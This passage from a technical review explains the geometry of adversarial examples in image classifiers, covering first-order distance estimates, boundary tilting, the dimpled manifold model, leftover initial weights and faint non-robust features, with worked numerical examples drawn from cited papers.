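The derivation assumes that the gradient stays constant up to the boundary. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) uses the function f(x) = (‖x‖² − r²)/2, which is zero on a sphere of radius r and whose gradient changes from point to point. In two dimensions with r = 1, the point (3, 3) has a score of 8.5 and a gradient of (3, 3). The first-order estimate of the distance to the circle is 2.0, but the true distance is 3.2. If the attacker can only move horizontally, half of the gradient's squared length lies in the permitted direction and the estimate is 2.8. But the horizontal line through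 (3, 3) never meets the circle, so no permitted perturbation reaches the boundary.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a condition on the score rules out such cases. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and let p be the length of its projection onto the permitted subspace. Moving a distance t against the projection lowers the score f(x) by at least pt − Lt²/2. This bound is largest at t = p/L, so the attacker can reach the boundary if f(x) is at most p²/(2L). In the example, p = 3 and L = 1, so the guarantee covers scores up to 4.5, well below 8.5.

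If the gradient's length is at least β everywhere on the image's side of the decision boundary, the boundary is at most f(x)/β away, so a large β guarantees that an adversarial example exists nearby. A large gradient at the image alone does not guarantee this.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The scores of such a network change linearly as the image moves, until a unit switches on or off. Suppose the score along one direction is f(t) = 1 + max(0, 1 − 10t). At t = 0 the score is 2 and its slope is −10, so the estimated distance to the decision boundary is 0.2. But the unit switches off at t = 0.1, and the score then stays at 1 however much farther the image moves. Dohmatob and colleagues report that the gradients of trained ReLU networks change little near each data point, so errors this large may be uncommon.

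Using the gradient of the loss instead of g causes another error. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−f)), and its gradient is g multiplied by −1/(1 + e^f). At f = 10 this multiplier is about −0.00005. The loss gradient lies along the same line as g, so its PCA proportion is unchanged, but it is so short that the estimated distance to the boundary would be much too large. Li and colleagues similarly warn that an image with a small loss gradient may still have an adversarial example nearby. With more than two classes, the loss gradient also mixes the gradients for several boundaries, so its direction can differ from that of the gradient for the nearest boundary.

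*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* compares the one-step estimate with DeepFool, an attack that repeats the linear estimate at each new point until it reaches the boundary. The one-step estimate can be much too large or much too small for an individual image, but when averaged over many images, the two methods gave similar comparisons between networks.

### Boundary tilting

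For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so the first-order distance to the boundary is exact. Tanay and Griffin compare such classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at a right angle at its midpoint, so if the averages are 2a apart, each is at distance a from the boundary.

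If the boundary is tilted by an angle θ about the midpoint, each average's distance from the boundary falls to a·cos θ. A tilt of 84 degrees therefore reduces the distance to about a tenth of its original value. The fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies along the line between the averages is cos²θ, so cos θ corresponds to √α_d. Tanay and Griffin show that their measure of the strength of adversarial examples depends only on θ. A tilt towards a low-variance direction changes hardly any classifications, so the adversarial examples can become arbitrarily strong without a matching loss of accuracy.

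The tilt of the decision boundary has been attributed to overfitting. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) illustrates this with a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 2s from 3s. When the images vary little in most directions, the classifier can combine many of these small variations to separate the training images perfectly, even if no flat boundary separates all 2s from all 3s.

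*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* gives a smaller example, in which a single training point lies on the wrong side of an otherwise good boundary. Without regularization, the boundary tilts strongly to classify that point correctly. L2 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, and with a large enough penalty the boundary stays upright and misclassifies the point. The penalty discourages tilting because a coordinate that varies little affects the score only if its weight is large. If its standard deviation is 0.01, a typical deviation changes the score by 1 only if the weight is 100. Tanay and Griffin find that under very strong regularization the classifier approaches the nearest-centroid classifier, whose adversarial examples are weakest.

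This explains how a linear classifier can fit its data well and still become vulnerable. Extending this explanation to deep networks requires further assumptions, because their gradients differ from image to image and no single angle describes the boundary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that standard training tilts a deep network's boundary along low-variance directions and that adversarial training removes the tilt.

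### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose a picture for curved boundaries in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their example, all images lie on a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with small clusters of red and blue examples arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a two-layer network on such data, the decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

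In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the first, called clinging, the decision boundary starts with a random orientation and each correction pushes it towards misclassified examples, so it soon lies close to the image manifold everywhere. In the slower second phase, called dimpling, the boundary bends just enough to pass on the correct side of each example. An attacker then needs only a small step perpendicular to the manifold to cross the boundary, while a path along the manifold to images of the other class is much longer.

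A simple score with this shape is f(u, z) = s(u) + c(z − ½), where u is a position on the sheet and z is the height. The boundary lies at height z = ½ − s(u)/c, so the vertical distance from an image to the boundary is |s(u)|/c, and the dimples become shallower as c grows. Shamir and colleagues argue that training favours a large vertical gradient because the boundary then has to bend only gently. But a larger c doesn't make the training images easier to fit, because they all have z = ½. The argument is more plausible if the images vary a little in height in a way that helps predict the label.

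The first version of the model, from 2021, includes a test that supports this objection. Shamir and colleagues generated artificial data in 128 dimensions, mapped it into 3,072 dimensions, and assigned labels according to a flat division of the original space. They then divided the length of an adversarial step by the length of its projection onto the known tangent space. This ratio is about 4.9 for a random direction. With a linear map, it was 1.0001, so the step lay almost entirely within the data's subspace. With two curved maps, it was 32.8 and 18.1, so the steps pointed off the manifold much more than a random direction would.

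They explain the linear result by arguing that leaving the manifold does not help the network when a flat boundary already separates the classes. The result may depend on the network's initial weights, since Melamed and colleagues later proved that two-layer networks can have large gradients perpendicular to a flat subspace after training. The results on curved manifolds are the best quantitative evidence for the model, because the tangent spaces are known exactly and the ratios are far above chance.

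The evidence for a clinging phase in real networks is less direct. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell over the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That matches the two phases, but the distance doesn't show how the boundary is oriented. The boundary can also be close to the images without having moved towards them, because in high-dimensional spaces, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge, it is already close before training. Dohmatob and colleagues cite proofs of this for wide ReLU networks with random weights, where a perturbation about √D times shorter than a typical data point can cross the boundary.

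### Attacks along and away from the manifold

Shamir and colleagues also attacked networks trained on real images, using autoencoders to estimate each image's tangent space. They ran PGD without restrictions, then with every step projected onto the tangent space, and then with every step projected onto the directions perpendicular to it. The table gives the mean L2 distance to an adversarial example for each attack. The "length ratio" in the table is a vector's length divided by the length of its projection onto the tangent space.

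| Data | Tangent dimensions | Length ratio, random direction | Length ratio, PGD perturbation | Distance, any direction | Distance, on-manifold | Distance, off-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.68 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.152 |

The first-order formula predicts that, if the unrestricted perturbation follows the gradient, its length ratio equals the factor by which restricting it to on-manifold directions increases the distance. The length ratios are 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, and the distances increased by factors of 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. The formula also predicts that removing the on-manifold directions increases the distance by only 2% to 4%, and the measured increases were 1% to 3%. The first-order estimate works well despite curvature and ReLU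 switching, at least for these averages.

This agreement leaves less for the dimpled manifold model to explain. On-manifold attacks would need perturbations five to seven times longer even if the gradients pointed in random directions. The ratio was above chance only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it was about half the chance value. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can classify its digits well, as in their linear test.

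The estimated tangent spaces are also uncertain. The autoencoders were trained on only two classes each, planes and cars for CIFAR-10 and goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues computed each tangent space at the autoencoder's reconstruction of an image. They report that the CIFAR-10 reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the originals, about 26 times the distance to an adversarial example. The on-manifold attack on CIFAR-10 also took steps of length 1.2, ten times as long as those of the unrestricted attack, so it may have overshot the boundary and made the measured distance too large.

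Shamir and colleagues also predict that adversarial training deepens the dimples, forcing the boundary to make sharper turns. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, however, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature at the boundary points that attacks found near 50 CIFAR-10 images, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter there. This doesn't rule out deeper dimples, because a deep dimple can have a nearly flat floor and make its sharp turns elsewhere.

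### Where perturbations lie in the PCA spectrum

Principal directions avoid the need for an autoencoder, and the first-order formula explains why Li and colleagues found almost the same PCA curve for perturbations as for gradients. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* provides more detail from 12 networks, three for each of four image-classification tasks. For each network, it uses DeepFool to find boundary points near 10,000 images and divides the principal directions into three groups:

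- The top directions, which together account for 70% of the variance in the images, received less than about 1% of the perturbation.
- The middle directions, which account for the next 29%, received the largest shares individually.
- The lowest directions, which account for the last 1%, received little individually but usually 40% to 80% in total.

These shares are computed from the components' absolute sizes rather than their squares, so we can't compare them directly with α_d. Many small components count for more in a sum of absolute sizes than in a sum of squares. If one component is 1 and a hundred others are 0.1 each, the hundred small ones make up 91% of the total by absolute size but only 50% of the squared length.

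The groups contain very different numbers of directions, so their totals are weak evidence that perturbations avoid the top directions or favour the lowest ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest group includes at least 2,272 of the 3,072 directions, so at least 74% of a random perturbation would fall in it. The top group has fewer than 98 directions, so less than about 3% would fall there by chance. The peak in the middle is more informative because it comes from comparing individual directions.

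This peak counts against the idea that a perturbation moves an image towards the average image of another class, since such a path would probably follow high-variance directions. The dissertation suggests that the dimples may form along the middle directions, but its measurements don't show the boundary's shape. The distributions were similar for most networks trained on the same task, which may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

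The dissertation also measured the distance to the boundary within a subspace of top principal directions. Perturbations within this subspace were clearly visible. In one clothing image, a faint shoe shape appeared over a pair of trousers. The restricted distance predicted how accurately a network would classify new images much better than the unrestricted distance did, with average scores of 28.1 and 5.7 on a standard benchmark. So a network can classify new images well, with a boundary far from the images along the main directions, and still be vulnerable to perturbations in other directions.

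### Small subspaces that contain attacks

An attacker may need only a few of the thousands of directions available for an adversarial perturbation. Dohmatob and colleagues study attacks restricted to a k-dimensional subspace V and measure the share of images that a perturbation within V can push across the decision boundary. A subspace is useful to the attacker if, for most images, the gradient's projection onto it has a substantial fraction of the gradient's length. This fraction plays the role of √α_d, but the attacker can choose any V, including one unrelated to the principal directions of the images.

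The gradient's projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace has about √(k/D) of the gradient's length. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an earlier attack, SimBA, which changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of ImageNet images, out of about 150,000, and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. That many random coordinates contain on average 1.1% of the gradient's squared length, so to first order the perturbation must be about 9.5 times longer than an unrestricted one. The unrestricted ImageNet distance in the table is 0.149, so the restricted perturbation has a length of about 1.4, or a typical change of 0.035 in each of the 1,665 values. Random subspaces work because even ten times the unrestricted distance is still small.

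An attacker who knows the network's gradients can use a much smaller subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues scale each image's gradient to length 1 and apply PCA to these vectors instead of to the images. Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix. They prove that the share of images whose gradient has a projection onto the top k components shorter than a fraction a of its length is at most (1 − s)/(1 − a²), as long as a² is less than s. If s = 0.9, at least 86% of images have at least half of the gradient's length in this subspace, so restricting the attack to it at most doubles the first-order estimate of their distance to the decision boundary.

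With k = 1, the attacker moves every image along the same direction, called a universal adversarial perturbation. Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 8s. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and moving images along its eigenvector fooled the network at a rate that rose quickly with step length. A low-dimensional subspace is therefore enough to fool the network on many images when they lie close to the boundary and have similar gradients, provided the gradients don't change too much over the step.

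Paiton and colleagues searched for close decision boundaries around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They found the shortest perturbation that caused a misclassification, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and repeated this to collect up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions per image. They also sampled random directions within the subspaces spanned by these perturbations. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, which contradicts the early hypothesis that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets. For networks with standard training, even the perturbations in the 50th direction were hard to see.

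A flat boundary would partly explain the slow growth in distance, because the typical distance to it in a random direction within an n-dimensional subspace containing the gradient grows only as √n. Flat boundaries less easily explain the number of perpendicular directions. If the scores were exactly linear and the search exact, a network with ten classes could have at most nine such directions, one for each wrong class. Apart from any effects of an inexact search and the limits on pixel values, the remaining 41 must depend on changes in the gradient between the image and the boundary, which the first-order distance ignores.

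## First explanation: weights that training never changes

Even before training, when its weights are random, a network has adversarial examples very close to any image. From 2020 on, several papers proved this for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves it for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. With probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step changes the classification of an image x. If most pixel values are not close to zero, this step has length on the order of ‖x‖/√D, where D is again the number of pixel values. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not grow too fast, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

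Trained networks are no longer random, so these results do not apply to them directly. But Melamed and colleagues show that some of the initial randomness can survive training. If the training images do not vary at all in some direction, gradient descent never changes the weights in that direction, so the network stays as sensitive to that direction as it was before training.

### Why the perpendicular weights stay fixed

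Melamed and colleagues study a network with one layer of m hidden units and a single output:

N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_m max(0, w_m·x).

Each hidden unit takes the dot product of the image with its own weight vector wᵢ, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight uᵢ. The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Each entry of wᵢ is initially drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D. Each output weight is set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed, so gradient descent adjusts only the vectors wᵢ. The loss for an image x with label y = ±1 is log(1 + e^(−yN(x))).

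The training images all lie in a d-dimensional subspace, so the dimension gap ℓ = D − d is the number of independent directions perpendicular to it.

The derivative of N(x) with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx if unit i is active, meaning that wᵢ·x is positive, and zero otherwise. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss on one training image is a number times that image. With n training images, a step of gradient descent therefore changes wᵢ by

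Δwᵢ = c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n,

where the coefficients depend on the labels, the current scores and the step size. Every image on the right lies in the subspace, so their weighted sum does too, and Δwᵢ has no perpendicular part. This is true of every step. The perpendicular part of wᵢ, written ŵᵢ, is therefore exactly the same after training as before.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from MNIST. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so a weight attached to one of them is always multiplied by zero. The weight therefore has no effect on the training loss and receives no updates. If a corner pixel is brighter in a new image, the network multiplies the pixel's value by the weight's arbitrary initial value.

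*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) had already described this effect in linear models, using the term "frozen subspace" for the directions in which training leaves the weights unchanged. The effect can also arise when the images vary in every direction, if there are fewer training examples than input dimensions. The paper recommends small initial weights to improve accuracy on new data, not robustness to attacks.

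### How large the leftover gradient is

At an image x in the subspace, the input gradient of N is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the k active units, and its off-manifold part is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the same units. Since ŵᵢ·x = 0, the perpendicular weights have no influence on which units are active, so the k vectors in this sum are still independent random draws. Each ŵᵢ has ℓ random components of variance 1/D, and the output weights contribute a factor of 1/m to the variance. The squared length of the sum is therefore kℓ/(mD) on average. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the initial weights, the length of the off-manifold part is at least

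√(kℓ / (2mD)).

Here k/m is the fraction of hidden units active at x, and ℓ/D is the fraction of directions perpendicular to the data. With 784 inputs, data in 32 dimensions and half the units active, ℓ is 752 and the lower bound is √(0.5 × 752 / 1,568), or about 0.49. The paper also proves an upper bound twice as large, or about 0.98.

To see whether 0.49 is a steep slope, suppose pixel values are typically about 1, so an image has a length of about 28, and images of different classes are also about 28 apart. An average slope of 2/28, or about 0.07, is then enough for the score to fall from +1 at one image to −1 at another. The off-manifold slope is at least about seven times as steep.

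By the first-order formula, an image with a score of 1 is at most about 2 from the decision boundary, and this distance grows in proportion to the score. Melamed and colleagues argue that the lowest scores among the training images grow no faster than a power of log D, because the derivative of the loss shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so training almost stops once every image is classified confidently. The length of an image grows like √D, which is much larger than a power of log D only when D is large. At D = 784, an image with a score of 5 could still be 10 from the boundary, more than a third of its length.

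### One direction for every image

A steep gradient does not guarantee a nearby boundary, because ReLU units can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation and prove that it changes the classification. They add the vectors ŵᵢ of all units with negative output weights and subtract those of all units with positive output weights to get a vector q.

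Suppose an image with a positive score moves along q. The input to a negative unit i changes in proportion to ŵᵢ·q, which is the squared length of ŵᵢ plus or minus its dot products with the other m − 1 perpendicular vectors. The squared length is about ℓ/D. The dot products add up to only about √(ℓm)/D, because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular. If ℓ is much larger than m, the squared length dominates and the input to every negative unit rises. By the same argument, the input to every positive unit falls. The active negative units then lower the score, and no positive unit can offset the drop.

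An image with a negative score has to move along −q instead. The vector q does not depend on the image, so an attacker can use the same line for every image and adjust only the length of the step.

The off-manifold part of the gradient points along a different line from q, because it includes only the units that are active at one image. With half the units active, the two lines are about 45 degrees apart. An attacker who steps against the gradient may also succeed, but the proof does not cover this case, because positive units that are inactive at the image might switch on during the step and raise the score again. q includes those units, so their inputs also fall when the attacker uses q.

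The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²D), many times the network's width m. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their proof technique. The limitation is severe, since with 784 inputs and ℓ = 752 the theorem covers networks with at most three hidden units. A network with 100 hidden units would need about 64,000 surplus dimensions.

The bound on the perturbation's length is also large at this scale. It is 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(D/ℓ), where k′ counts the active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to the score. With three units and k′ = 1, the bound is about 35 times the score, so even for a score of 1 it exceeds the length of the image. The theorem describes what happens as D becomes very large, and we can learn little from it about a network for MNIST.

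*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves a later result for wide networks that replace ReLU with a smooth function whose slope never falls below a positive constant. The off-manifold part of the gradient hardly changes over perpendicular distances much shorter than √D, provided the width is at least of the order of ℓ, and ℓ is of the order of D. Stepping against the off-manifold gradient should therefore reach the boundary at about the first-order distance, so the special direction q is unnecessary. This result, too, is for large D.

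### Two remedies

If the off-manifold gradient comes from leftover initial weights, shrinking those weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues derive two ways to do this.

The first is to start with smaller weights. If the initial entries of wᵢ have standard deviation β, the off-manifold part of the gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). The usual β is 1/√D. Reducing it to 1/(D√2) makes the off-manifold gradient at most 1/√D. When D = 784, this β is about 40 times smaller than usual, and the gradient is at most 0.036. To first order, an image with a score of 1 is then at least 28 from the boundary in off-manifold directions, which equals the length of the image vector.

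The second is L2 regularization, also called weight decay. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, a gradient step of size η also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The training images keep rebuilding the on-manifold part of each weight vector, but nothing rebuilds the perpendicular part. After T steps it has shrunk to

(1 − ηλ)^T

times its initial size, and the bounds on the off-manifold gradient shrink by the same factor.

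Melamed and colleagues first tested both remedies in two dimensions. They placed seven points on a line and trained all the weights of a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. After ordinary training, a small step away from the line was enough to cross the decision boundary. When they divided the initial weights by three, or added L2 regularization, the boundary moved much farther away in that direction. A five-layer network behaved the same way, although the theorems cover only two-layer networks.

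They then trained a three-layer network on two datasets with 784-dimensional inputs. One contained random points on a sphere in 28 dimensions, and the other contained MNIST digits projected onto their first 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's initial weights by increasingly large factors and ran PGD on 200 random points. One version of the attack was unrestricted, one stayed within the data's subspace, and one moved only perpendicular to it.

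With smaller initial weights, the unrestricted and perpendicular attacks needed longer perturbations, while the attack within the subspace needed about the same length. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a network deeper than the theory covers. But projecting the digits made them satisfy the theory's main assumption exactly, so the experiment does not show how much leftover weights matter for unmodified images.

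### Weight decay in practice

Image classifiers are usually trained with some weight decay. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each step shrinks the leftover weights by 0.005%. After 78,000 steps, about 200 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 128, they are down to (1 − 0.00005)^78,000, or about 2%, of their original size. In the example with 784 inputs, the off-manifold gradient would fall from 0.49–0.98 to 0.01–0.02, well below the slope of 0.07 needed to separate the classes.

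This calculation assumes a constant step size. Lowering the step size during training, as is common, slows the decay. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, speeds it up. After a long run with ordinary weight decay, leftover weights are therefore unlikely to account for much of the gradient. They matter more in short runs and in training without weight decay.

Izmailov and colleagues provide an independent test, although they studied corrupted images rather than adversarial ones. They compared regularized networks with Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks whose weights are drawn at random from a probability distribution. The training data narrow this distribution, but a weight that has no effect on the training loss keeps its original distribution, so it is as random as an initial weight that training never changed.

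First-layer weights along low-variance principal directions were close to zero in the regularized MNIST networks, but as spread out as the original distribution in the Bayesian networks. When Izmailov and colleagues added random noise to test images along the 50 directions of lowest variance, a regularized network remained accurate but the Bayesian average did not. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the penalty on large weights, without which the weights would have stayed at their initial values. Random noise is a milder test than an adversarial attack, but the result supports both the proposed mechanism and the weight penalty as a remedy.

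### Photographs and convolutional networks

Because photographs vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, the subspace that contains a collection of them is close to the whole pixel space, and ℓ is close to zero. The weights along low-variance directions receive small updates, because each update is a combination of images with small components in those directions. How much these updates change the weights depends on the labels and the length of training, which the theorem does not cover.

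The explanation is weaker still for convolutional networks, which make up most of the networks whose off-manifold gradients have been measured. As Izmailov and colleagues point out, a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image. The weight that multiplies a black corner pixel also multiplies pixels in the middle, so training does update it. Part of a first-layer weight vector stays untrained only if there is some direction in which the patches from every position in every training image never vary. A 3 × 3 patch in three colours has only 27 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and at most a few of the 27 could be frozen.

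A large dimension gap was not enough to turn the attack off the manifold in the network that Shamir and colleagues trained on artificial data with a flat manifold. The gap was 2,944, which should have made the network an ideal case for leftover weights, but the off-manifold part of the adversarial steps was only about 1.4% as long as the on-manifold part. Either the leftover weights were very small or the on-manifold gradient was very steep.

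### Training until convergence

Haldar and colleagues object that leftover weights lose their influence even without weight decay, if training continues long enough. They rely on an earlier theorem about networks like this one, trained with the logistic loss. Once the loss is small enough, the relative sizes of all the weights converge to values that satisfy the optimality conditions of the maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. These conditions make each wᵢ a weighted sum of training examples, so wᵢ has no perpendicular part if the examples lie in a linear subspace.

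This is consistent with the proof that ŵᵢ never changes. The overall size of the weights grows without limit during training while ŵᵢ stays the same, so ŵᵢ's share of the total tends to zero. The scores also grow, and the distance to the boundary in perpendicular directions grows with them.

However, the growth is extremely slow. Once an example is classified correctly with a high score f, its loss is about e^(−f), and each further training step raises the score by an amount roughly proportional to that loss. The number of steps needed to reach a given score therefore grows exponentially with the score. Going from 10 to 20 takes about e^10, or 22,000, times as many steps as reaching 10. No practical training run comes close to this limit.

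Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights still matter when training is finite, but deny that they are the main cause of off-manifold adversarial examples. In their simulations, smaller initial weights and weight decay each improved robustness only slightly. But they had shifted each cluster of their simulated data by a small random amount in every direction, so training could also build up off-manifold weights, which neither remedy prevents. The simulations therefore show that off-manifold vulnerability can have another source, but they do not test the effect of leftover initial weights when the data lie exactly in a subspace.

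### Deeper networks and curved manifolds

Other studies, which do not separate on-manifold from off-manifold directions, confirm that initial weights affect robustness in a wider range of networks. *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) finds that adding layers makes a network more robust on average under LeCun initialization but less robust under He initialization, which uses larger weights. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) show in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* that "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values, can worsen robustness when those values are badly scaled.

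In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) prove an upper bound on how much an attack can change a network's output. The bound increases with the size of the initial weights and the number of passes through the training data. They work mainly with graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, and extend the bound to deep networks in general. In its simplest form, the bound contains a factor for each layer that doubles with every pass. This factor is about 10³⁰ after 100 passes, which makes the bound almost useless for estimating the actual risk. Their experiments are more informative, and show that robustness can differ by up to 50% depending on how the initial weights are chosen.

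Melamed and colleagues leave the question open for curved manifolds. Their proof requires every training image to be perpendicular to the direction in question, which is usually not the case on a curved manifold. For example, if the parabola y = x²/2 is drawn on a sheet of paper, the vertical direction is normal to the curve at its lowest point. But points farther along the curve have vertical coordinates of up to ½, so training on them changes the vertical weights. Only the weights in the direction perpendicular to the paper keep their initial values. The explanation therefore applies only to directions perpendicular to every training image, not to all directions normal to the manifold.

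### Gradients that differ between networks

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* applies the theory to networks that classify text. It infers from the theorems, without measuring it, that off-manifold gradients stay very close to their initial values during training. It adds a proof that when two networks with the same two-layer architecture are trained on the same data from different random weights, the cosine of the angle between their off-manifold gradients is at most on the order of 1/√ℓ, so the two gradients are nearly perpendicular when ℓ is large.

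The paper uses this to find the words that matter for a classification. Its method is to train several additional networks, discard the words with large gradients, and keep those whose gradients agree most across the networks. The method was applied to film reviews, where each input has 32,000 numbers and about 6,000 principal components hold nearly all the variance. In a negative review, it picked out phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot", while the words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral. A few examples like this are weak evidence that the discarded gradients came from initial weights, since gradients can disagree between networks for other reasons.

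For image classifiers with ℓ = 752, the same theorem implies a cosine of around 0.04. To first order, a perturbation along one network's off-manifold gradient would then affect a second network only about 4% as much as an equally long one along the second network's own off-manifold gradient. Adversarial examples made for one image classifier would therefore rarely fool another, but in practice they often do. Whatever the gradients of separately trained networks have in common must come from something the networks share, such as their architecture or training data.

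## Second explanation: faint image features that predict the label

Li and colleagues attribute off-manifold gradients to the training data, which networks share even when they start from different random weights. They claim that networks come to rely on small-scale features, such as textures, because these separate the classes easily even though images differ little along them. On this account, training creates the off-manifold gradient because doing so lowers the loss.

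They illustrate the claim with images that all lie on a wavy surface whose crests belong to one class and whose troughs belong to the other. An almost flat boundary at mid-height separates the classes and is easy to learn. But it runs nearly parallel to the surface, so a small step up or down changes an image's classification. A robust boundary would have to cut through the surface at right angles and follow every wave, which is harder to learn.

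### A broad feature and a faint one

Suppose each image has two features and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Feature x₁ has mean y and standard deviation 1. Feature x₂ has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it is much fainter than x₁ but more reliable. If the noise is normal and independent, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84.1% of the time, and one that uses only x₂ is right 99.87% of the time.

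The most accurate classifier takes the sign of w·x, where each weight is the feature's mean for class +1 divided by its noise variance:

w = (1/1², 0.03/0.01²) = (1, 300).

The classifier is right 99.92% of the time. The vector w is the input gradient of its score, and 99.999% of w's squared length lies along x₂, which accounts for only 0.05% of the total variance. With one principal component, the PCA proportion is about 0.0003, whereas chance would give 0.5.

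The best classifier gives the centre of class +1, at (1, 0.03), a score of 10, so the centre is 10/300, or about 0.033, from that classifier's boundary. The centre is 1 from the boundary of the classifier that uses only x₁. If an attacker can move every image by 0.1, the best classifier's accuracy falls to almost zero, while the x₁ classifier's falls only from 84.1% to 81.6%.

Photographs probably contain no single direction as reliable as x₂. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) measured how well each principal direction of CIFAR-10 separates trucks from frogs, and found that the fainter directions were less useful. But adding many of them together, each with the sign of its correlation with the label, made one feature that was both useful and fragile. For example, the sign of a feature with mean 0.001y and standard deviation 0.01 matches the label only 54% of the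 time. The sign of the sum of 1,000 such independent features matches it 99.9% of the time, but each class centre is only √1000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.032 from the boundary.

### The Gaussian model

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) analyse the general case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Each class follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient is Σ⁻¹μ, while the line between the class centres runs along μ. Along a principal axis of Σ with variance σᵢ², the gradient's component is μᵢ/σᵢ². Dividing by the variance turns the gradient towards faint, low-variance directions, provided the classes differ along them. In the two-feature example, the gradient is 88 degrees away from μ.

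Ilyas and colleagues also calculate how much an attacker can add to the loss when larger perturbations incur a penalty of strength C. In D dimensions, the added loss is

Σᵢ (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ² − 1))² − D.

For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when every direction has the same variance. With C = 20 and two directions, it is 0.22 if both variances are 1 and 3.05 if they are 1.9 and 0.1. However, the loss in this theorem measures how improbable an image is given its class, and μ does not appear in the formula. A faint direction along which the classes do not differ therefore raises this loss without making the classifier easier to fool.

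In the same model, adversarial training replaces each variance σ² with σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4), where λ falls as the permitted perturbation grows. If λ = 10, the variances in the two-feature example rise from 1 and 0.0001 to about 1.19 and 0.103, and the faint feature's share of the gradient's squared length falls from 99.999% to 11%. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training brings the gradient closer to μ for the worst choice of μ, but not for every choice.

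### Planting a faint feature in CIFAR-10

To test whether deep networks also rely on faint features, Li and colleagues added one to CIFAR-10. They expressed each training image in terms of the dataset's principal directions and erased every component from the 800th onwards. Then they assigned one erased direction to each of the ten classes, starting at the 800th, and gave every image a fixed component c along the direction for its class. They chose c so that each direction kept its original variance. Since each class makes up a tenth of the images, c is about 3.3 times the original standard deviation.

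The directions before the 800th still held over 99% of the original variance and nearly everything a person would use to recognise the object. But after 190 passes through the data, the gradients of a DenseNet and a Wide-ResNet had almost no component in those directions. For both networks, α_d jumped at d = 800, where the planted signal began. If leftover weights had dominated the gradient, α_d would have risen gradually across the more than 2,000 erased directions.

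The experiment shows that standard training can make a network ignore large-scale features in favour of a faint one. But the planted signal was free of noise and identified the class perfectly, so the experiment does not show whether real photographs contain faint features useful enough to have this effect.

### Non-robust features in photographs

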